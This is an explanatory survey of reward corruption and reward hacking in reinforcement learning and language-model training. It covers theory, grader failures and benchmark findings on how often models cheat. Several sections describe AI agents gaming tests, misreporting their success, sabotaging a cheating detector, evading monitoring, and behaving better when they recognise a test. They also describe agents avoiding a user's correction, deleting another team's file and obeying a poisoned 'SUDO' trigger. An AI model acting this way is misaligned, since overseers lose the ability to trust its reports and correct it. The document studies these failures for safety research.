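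Without some limit on corruption, no agent can guarantee a better result than acting at random. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, which can be illustrated with two rooms. An agent observes a reward of 0 in the left room and 1 in the right room. If any reward may be corrupt, the true rewards could match the observed ones or be the reverse. An agent that picks the right room with probability p has an expected true reward of p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. The lower of these two values is highest at p = ½, which means choosing a room at random.

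The paper therefore helps the agent by also assuming that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high-reward states are common. It then compares an ordinary agent, which maximises observed reward, with a Bayesian agent, which maximises expected true reward. The Bayesian agent starts with beliefs about which states might be corrupt and updates them on everything it observes. It has no incentive to exploit corruption, so if it suspects that the shower's reward is false, it stays out of the shower.

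Both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. If n states are open to corruption, there are sets of environments in which either agent's long-run regret reaches 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 when n = 100. This happens because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. Once it has visited every state, it settles in the one its beliefs favour. But another environment in the set produces exactly the same observations, and there the favoured state is corrupt and nearly worthless. The agent can't distinguish the two environments, so it settles in that state anyway.

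The theorem concerns the worst case. On average, a Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs still does as well as its evidence allows. But somebody has to supply those beliefs, and no amount of experience will correct them if the only evidence about each state's reward comes from that state itself.

### Feedback about a state from somewhere else

The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while in a different one. In the two-room example, we assume that at most one room is corrupt. A corrupt room distorts every report the agent receives there, including reports about the other room.

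| What the agent can observe | Reports received on the left | Reports received on the right | True rewards (left, right) that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | Left is 0 | Right is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms from either room | Left is 0, right is 1 | Left is 0, right is 1 | (0, 1) |

In the top row, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both rooms to be corrupt. The right room's reward of 1 may be false, and the agent cannot find out by observing more. In the bottom row, the two sets of reports agree, so a false report would mean that both rooms are corrupt. The agent knows that at most one is, so it can conclude that the reports are true.

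If the two rooms had disagreed, the agent could not have told which to believe. The general theorem therefore assumes that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be wrong, so the majority must be right. Under these conditions the agent can learn every true reward, and the average regret of the Bayesian agent that failed earlier falls to zero.

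Such evidence could come from careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in the laboratory, or from stories, which can describe almost any situation and be told almost anywhere. Watching what people do is less reliable because a person's choice mostly reveals the value of the states they could reach next. This may leave too few independent observations of each state, and the paper constructs a case in which an agent learning this way settles in a corrupt state.

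The model depends on the limit q, which is plausible for a faulty sensor that misleads the agent only in some places, but much less plausible for a human evaluator with a consistent blind spot, who gives the same wrong answer wherever the agent asks. The model also assumes that the pattern of corruption stays fixed, so it does not cover an agent whose actions create new corruption.

### Choosing at random among the better options

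Where this kind of cross-checking is unavailable, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, means choosing at random among the options that look good instead of the one that looks best.

In the sweet food example, one food in 1,000 has sweetness 8 and no nourishment. An agent that samples 5,000 foods and eats the sweetest nearly always eats this rare food, for a regret of 3.97. If the agent instead eats a random food from the sweetest tenth of its sample, about 1% of that tenth are the rare food, and the rest have sweetness 4 and nourishment 4. Its average nourishment is then 3.96, and its regret is 0.04.

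*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a bound for an agent that visits every state, picks at random one whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. Call the number of states it can pick from m. At most q of them are corrupt and in the worst case worth nothing, so the expected true reward per step is at least δ(1 − q/m). The assumption that good states are common means that, out of N states, at least (1 − δ)N qualify. Putting that in for m and choosing the best δ, which is 1 − √(q/N), gives

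$$\text{average regret} \le 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2.$$

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states meet it, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06.

Randomness helps because an agent that seeks the highest observed reward goes straight to any state whose reward is falsely high, so corruption that is rare overall is common among the states it prefers. Randomness would not help if corruption struck states at random. Many reinforcement learning agents take occasional random actions to explore, but this does not give the same protection, because they still return to the corrupt state most of the time.

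A small experiment tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary agent (Q-learning) | Quantilising agent, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising agent, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
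| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The ordinary agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better when there were several goals, though their results varied widely between runs. With a single goal and a high threshold, quantilising hardly helped. The grid had few good tiles, so the theorem's assumption did not hold.

The method works when acceptable options greatly outnumber corrupt ones that look at least as good. Its main weakness is that a hard task may have only a few acceptable options. Most tasks also do not let an agent collect reward by standing still. The paper extends the method to choose between whole policies, but calls that version unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy first.

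### Judging the future by the present reward function

Quantilisation leaves an agent's motive for tampering in place and makes tampering a less likely choice. Everitt and colleagues looked for designs that remove the motive. One idea, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007, is that an agent should judge future events by the reward function it has now. Let R_t be the reward function installed at time t, and let the agent be making its plan at time k. The two designs maximise different sums:

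$$\text{ordinary agent: } \sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{present-reward agent: } \sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t).$$

An agent with ten steps left could collect a diamond at each step for 1 point, or it could use the first step to rewrite its reward function so that it gets 100 points for each remaining step of doing nothing. The ordinary agent compares 10 points with 900 and rewrites the function. The present-reward agent scores the second plan at 0 because that plan collects no diamonds, so it chooses to collect them.

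This leaves open what the agent should assume about its own later behaviour if somebody changes its reward function. Everitt and colleagues show why that matters with a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks and penalises it for diamonds. A user on the agent's route will correct the mistake if the agent passes. Two tiles also let the agent change the rewards itself.

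| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Present-reward, expecting its later actions to follow any new reward function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present-reward, planning as if its later actions will follow the present reward function | Passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent in the middle row foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, which is bad according to its current reward function, so it acts to preserve the mistaken function. The agent in the bottom row plans without considering how a correction would change its behaviour, so it has no reason to seek or avoid one. It accepts the correction because the user happens to be on its route. The middle design would be preferable if accidental changes to the reward function were a bigger danger than mistakes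 in it.

The claim that the agent in the bottom row has no motive to influence its reward function depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function. The second is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the reward function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to make them more willing to cooperate.

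The design does not stop the agent from tampering with the information that goes into the reward function. In a second grid world, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens, and a fixed reward function that counts visible diamonds will reward it for the pictures. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image, because sticking on a picture does not change the agent's belief that there is no diamond there. But this requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal the truth. Otherwise the agent could get high reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets.

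The design also doesn't make the reward a good one. If nobody corrects the function that rewards collecting rocks, the agent will collect rocks. The analysis covers only what the best policy for a given objective would do. It doesn't address Turner's question of whether training produces an agent that pursues that objective at all.

### Steering what the reward will be

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward cannot prepare for them. An agent that knows it is still learning its reward can plan for those changes, but it might steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this is possible.

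Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child can earn a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and so can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask, and so asks the mother. They call a learning process like this riggable.

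A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. Write h for a complete history of actions and observations. The condition is that

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

does not depend on π, and the same must hold from any point partway through. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, asking either one gives a 50% chance of each reward function, so the child cannot tilt the odds.

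Riggable processes can lead to plainly wasteful behaviour. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother under both reward functions. The child still asks her and scores 10 − 1 = 9, because the alternative is to become a doctor and score 1. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more, whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind when the process is unriggable, but that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

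However, being unriggable is not enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because each reward function still has a 50% chance of being chosen, but the agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

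The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. The right reward function then depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the agent can discover but not alter:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The child's case meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals which career is right without affecting it. The condition fails if the parents' answers are independent, because when they disagree, the right career depends on whom the child asks.

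Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging the note.

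Armstrong and colleagues tried this in a small grid containing money, a stethoscope and the two parents, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go and ask the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct. In the top two rows of the table, the agents know in advance what the parents will say.

| The parents' answers | Ordinary agent | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
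|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Independent, each career equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

The middle row is the most troubling. The ordinary agent's reward is the average of the two functions until it asks, so the money is worth 5 to it. It avoids both parents because it knows that either would say "doctor".

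The counterfactual design has drawbacks. The agent must predict what would have happened under the default policy, which may be hard outside a small grid. It may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance.

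Even then, the agent may speed up its learning in ways nobody wants. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The agent's evidence can also be inaccurate even if it has no motive to steer its learning, as the Bayesian agent in the corrupt environments showed. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs, so that the agent learns its reward by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will change that process. It would then have no reason to stop its developers from replacing the process if it began to go wrong.

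## Learned graders in the training of language models

Language models learn much of their behaviour from graders that can make mistakes. A grader may be a reward model fitted to human comparisons or another language model that marks answers against a list of criteria. Ordinary training moves the model towards answers that its grader overrates, so training can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with the grader.

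### How training finds a grader's mistakes

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, shows how this happens. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the grader gives each answer a score $R_i$. The method then computes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

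Suppose 15 of 16 answers score 0.60, and the last one scores 0.61 only because it opens with a tidy bulleted summary. Its $\hat A_i$ is about 3.9. A far better answer that scored 0.90 would get the same value, because dividing by σ removes the size of the lead. When a group of answers is otherwise equally good, a tiny grading error can therefore reinforce an answer as strongly as a real improvement would.

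If the grader overrates answers that open with a summary on most prompts, the model will soon open nearly every answer with one. Summaries then no longer make one answer score higher than another, and training begins to reinforce something else the grader overrates. Eventually the answers may be unlike any the developers used to check the grader. A penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this drift, but it doesn't correct the grader.

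Researchers cannot detect overoptimisation from the proxy score alone, because that score keeps rising. They therefore have a second, more trusted grader score the same answers, and they keep its "gold" score out of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. When they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. With best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold reward was roughly d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value.

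### When a rubric is the reward

In that experiment the large model's score was the truth by definition. Developers have no such luxury when they train a model to give medical advice or explain a field of research. Many now write a rubric for each prompt, and a language model acts as judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

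where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 if not.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable this reward remains during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, once on medical rubrics and once on science rubrics, with gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to provide the training reward.

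In the medical test, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell by about 3 points over the next 360 steps, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. The gold score fell further in the science test, from 67.5% to about 46%.

A gold judge that was merely stricter by a fixed amount would lower the whole gold curve equally, so it could not make the curve fall while the proxy rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not rule out a gold judge whose errors change as the answers change. But the answers also point to exploitation. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the maximum length. The proxy judge's errors were also almost all in the model's favour. It often marked criteria as met when the gold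 judge did not, and seldom did the reverse.

### Marking on part of the rubric

A fixed rubric gives the model a fixed target. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", also recur across prompts, so a single trick can raise the reward on almost all of them. To counter this, Yang and colleagues remove a random part of each rubric at every training step and compute the reward from the rest. The same shortened rubric applies to all 16 answers to a prompt, because scores from different rubrics would not be comparable. The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra computation. They compare it to using several reward models together (an ensemble), but it requires running only one.

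Dropping criteria does not change which answers the reward favours on average, but it does change how steadily the reward favours them. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 5 points on the full rubric, before any rescaling. One gets its whole lead from a single heavy criterion, and the other gets half a point from each of ten light ones. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first answer's lead is either 5 or 0, while the second's is usually between about 1.7 and 3.3. Both leads average 2.5, but the model gets a much noisier signal for the trick that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

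The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, in percent, at three model sizes.

| Test and model size | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
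| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never hurt on average in these runs, but the best fraction varied with no clear pattern. Dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical test did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. At 8 billion parameters, the largest gains came on criteria that take some work to meet. For example, with half the rubric dropped, the share of context-awareness criteria that the gold judge marked as met rose from 31% to 44%, while the share for communication criteria barely changed.

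Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate good answers from bad did worse than leaving the rubric alone, with an average gold score of 27.0% in the medical test. Yang and colleagues suggest that this concentrates pressure on the criteria that the model is learning to game.

Dropping criteria at random is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the trick. Dropping similar criteria as a block solves this, and it improved the gold score further in both tests at every size.

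Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. In the science test at 8 billion parameters, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the rubric dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who can get an occasional gold score would do better to stop at the peak, since even the model trained on the full rubric reached 67.5% there, well above any of the late averages. Dropout is most useful to developers who have no gold score or can't tell when to stop. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

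### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

Developers usually choose a grader by how often it picks the answer people preferred. A grader can do well on this measure and still have faults that training will exploit. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied graders that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In one example, someone says their presentation went terribly. One reply is kind and happens to use bullet points, and the other is clinical. The grader correctly prefers the kind reply, but gives the bullet points as its reason. A model trained on that grader could learn to use bullet points without learning to be kind.

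Two graders with nearly the same accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

To look for a cause, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and then check whether the grader's reasoning matched it. They also trained two new versions of Qwen3-14B. One earned reward for every correct verdict, and the other only when its reasoning also matched the reference. These are the results on HelpSteer3, one of three sets of comparisons they used.

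| Grader | Correct verdicts | Share of those with unsound reasons | Correct for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the grader slightly more accurate but made its reasoning worse. Lai and colleagues report that language models trained with graders whose reasoning was checked improved in every area they tested.

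The comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is suggestive at best, because the two graders differ in many ways besides their reasoning. The measure also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. As would be expected from that role, Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest unsound reasons when tested as a grader (5.6% on HelpSteer3). A grader's written reasons also may not be what produced its verdict. The main practical lesson, however, depends only on the two training runs. Developers could not have told from a difference of less than one point in accuracy which grader would ruin a model.

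### Preferences that flip

Another way to test a grader is to change the answers in ways that should not matter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tries three kinds of change. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if a change reverses the model's preference between them without altering their content or which one people prefer.

The gentlest method is paraphrase. A program finds the words that most affect the reward model's score, and GPT-4o replaces them with synonyms, repeating until the model's ranking of two replies flips. In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. The reward model at first scores a reply that suggests deep breathing higher than one that expresses gladness that the user enjoys drinking. After light rewording of both replies, it scores the second higher.

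The second kind adds stock phrases to the answers. For the question of when the Declaration of Independence was signed, the reward model correctly scores August 2, 1776 higher than July 4. It scores July 4 higher when the right answer carries a warning that it may be misleading and the wrong one ends with an assurance that it is helpful and safe. In the third kind, someone has poisoned the reward model's training data so that a meaningless word in the prompt, such as "SUDO", reverses the model's preferences.

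These examples come from a deliberate search, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. But training is also a search, and it could easily lead a model to praise its own answers. The added phrases are a less clean test than the paraphrases because a reader who did not know the right date might reasonably be put off by a warning, so people's preferences might not stay the same.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes unstable preferences to features that predict quality in the training data but stop predicting it under small changes. It identifies these features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppressing the suspect features, or learning a correction from them, substantially reduced wrong preferences without retraining the reward model. Causal reward models are meant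 to keep such features from affecting the reward in the first place.

### What else a model learns by cheating

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to exploit faulty graders changes in ways beyond giving bad answers. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew had exploitable tests. One way to cheat was to exit the program with the code that signals success before any test ran.

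The model learned to cheat, and at about the point where it was cheating in more than 2% of attempts, its scores began to rise on all six of the researchers' measures of misaligned behaviour, although nothing in the training rewarded that behaviour. In half of its replies to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful ones. When it worked on code for a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. The scores did not rise in a comparison run on the same tasks in which the researchers discouraged cheating.

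Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of the bad behaviour in place when it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped. It still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

According to the researchers' explanation, as summarised in Intelligibberish's *Tell Your AI Cheating Is OK* (2026), models learn from ordinary text that cheating goes along with other bad conduct, so a model rewarded for forbidden cheating becomes more like a character who does forbidden things. If the developers allow the cheating, it no longer implies other bad conduct. The result fits this explanation well, since allowing the cheating changed its meaning but hardly changed the amount. Intelligibberish reports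 that Anthropic now uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

The study does not show how often this would happen on its own, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where they worked. Permission also does not reduce the cheating. A model trained this way has had a lot of practice at fooling tests, and its developers have to rely on it to stop when they withdraw permission.

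### How often current models cheat

The broadest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further details and figures for more models.

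| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The small differences at the top mean little, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

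Within Anthropic's Opus line, the rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% in one version, a change from the earlier pattern. NIST, the US standards institute, describes work in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more.

Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models often did not admit to cheating afterwards. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier test of 13 models, had already found rates as low as 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and as high as 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

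Whether a model appears to cheat can depend on how its task is worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had OpenAI's Astra play a chess program in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang told Astra that its own ability meant what it could work out by its own reasoning, it used no engine in any of five games, and lost. Some of what a benchmark counts as cheating may be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, though that does not explain why Astra did not disclose the engine.

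### Better goals, or better knowledge of graders

A falling rate has at least two possible explanations. Newer models may be more inclined to do the task as intended, or they may be better at working out what a grader will penalise. The second is plausible, given that OpenAI's o3 relied more on its beliefs about its grader as training went on.

One way to separate them is to vary whether a model thinks anyone is measuring its conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task built to tempt models into a shortcut. One version of the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

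| Model | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, with the line | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 1.9 |

The line nearly stopped Fable 5.2 from cheating but hardly affected the older model, so some of Fable 5.2's good behaviour seems to depend on recognising a test. Without the line, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than its predecessor. This might reflect better goals, but peralice considers the task an obvious trap, so the model may have recognised the test anyway.

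Two further observations support the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a coding task that nobody had built as a trap but whose scoring had exploitable flaws. In some runs that looked honest at first, it had also described its solution with numbers slightly different from those in its code. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

A more charitable reading is that the added line clarifies that the score is not the goal, much as Hoang's definition clarified for Astra what counted as its own ability. A model trying to do what its users intended would respond to both. To rule this out, a test would have to indicate to the model that somebody is watching without giving it new information about what they want.

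*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The agents evidently responded to what the grader would accept, but they may also have taken an accepted cheat as a sign that the people in charge didn't mind. A low rate of cheating by an agent working alone may therefore not carry over to a team.

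The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* gives weak evidence that cheating is partly a broader habit. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a nonexistent software tool. If both habits weakened together, that would suggest the models had changed in more than their knowledge of one kind of test. But a developer that penalised both in training would produce the same correlation, and the post lists developers' priorities as a possible common cause.

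Ordinary use should be more revealing than benchmarks, because the model has less reason to expect a grader. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Agents evaded monitoring in about as many, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. Zhang published these figures in August 2026, before the newest models came out. If the newest models' goals have improved, their rates of this behavior should have fallen in real sessions as well as on benchmarks, but nobody has published that comparison yet.

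## Keeping uncertainty about the reward

A reward model scores every answer, even one unlike any in its training data, and the score alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Several methods try to supply that information by treating a reward, whether hand-written or learned, as evidence about the intended objective. They make the agent more cautious where that evidence is lacking. Quantilisation is cruder because it treats all high-scoring options as equally doubtful.

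### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with certain environments in mind and keep it if the agent behaves well there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should therefore read the reward as a statement about those environments only. They model how likely a designer is to choose a proxy R̂ when the true reward is R*:

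$$P(\hat R \mid R^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J^*_{\text{train}}(\hat R)\big).$$

Here J*_train(R̂) is the true return of an agent that follows R̂ in the training environment, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward:

$$P(R^* \mid \hat R) \propto P(\hat R \mid R^*)\, P(R^*).$$

Their example is a robot that encounters lava, though its designer expected only dirt and grass. Suppose the robot can reach its target in training by crossing either 6 cells of dirt or 4 cells of grass. It loses 1 point for every cell it crosses, and the designer's reward subtracts 2 more for each cell of grass but nothing more for lava. The only other reward the designer considered would have sent the robot over the grass. In the new environment, a short route crosses 2 cells of dirt and 2 of lava, while a detour crosses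 14 cells of dirt. The table compares three candidate rewards that are equally likely beforehand, with β = 1.

| Candidate true reward | True return in training (dirt, grass) | Chance of choosing this proxy | Probability afterwards | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy as written | −6, −12 | 99.8% | 47% | −4 | −14 |
| Lava costs 9 more | −6, −12 | 99.8% | 47% | −22 | −14 |
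| Grass costs nothing extra | −6, −4 | 12% | 6% | −4 | −14 |

The third candidate loses most of its probability, because a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have sent the robot across it. The other two stay equally likely, since they lead to the same behaviour wherever there is no lava.

A robot that takes the proxy reward literally follows the short route across the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward does the same, because that route averages −12.5 and the detour averages −14. Keeping uncertainty about the reward does not help if the planner considers only the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour, at −14 compared with −22 for the short route.

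In simulated grids, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings for each cell. The method still worked well when the proxy was a simple function of those readings, but it did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that sorted cells into dirt, grass and target. The classifier's labels are not a weighted sum of the readings, so the method had to find a weighted sum that matched the resulting behaviour as well as work out how uncertain to be.

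Worst-case planning works only if all the candidates share a zero point. If we add 100 to every route's reward under the second candidate, the detour still scores higher under that candidate, but the candidate no longer supplies the worst case for either route, so the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each candidate's rewards against a reference. In their tests, the best reference was the robot's average behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour when it is unsure.

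### Several reward models instead of one

The usual way to estimate uncertainty about a learned reward is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points. If the models give an answer different scores, the training data probably did not contain enough information to determine how good the answer is.

Developers then have to combine the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula that covers the common rules:

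$$\tilde R = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\hat R/\tau}\big],$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards and τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. Suppose four reward models give an answer 3 points and a fifth gives it −2, while all five give a second answer 1.5. When τ is very large, the formula gives the plain mean, and the first answer wins with 2.0. At τ = 10 it still wins with 1.8, but at τ = 1 its score falls to −0.4. As τ approaches zero, the formula gives the lowest score, −2. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, another common rule, approximates the same formula.

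Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much ensembles of reward models help. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each version. All 25 were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in training. But two reward models from different pretrained versions disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

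In a summarising task, reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model scored the results. With a single reward model, the chosen summary scored higher than one from the starting model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models built from the same pretrained version, and to 90% with five built from different pretrained versions. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean usually did about as well as any.

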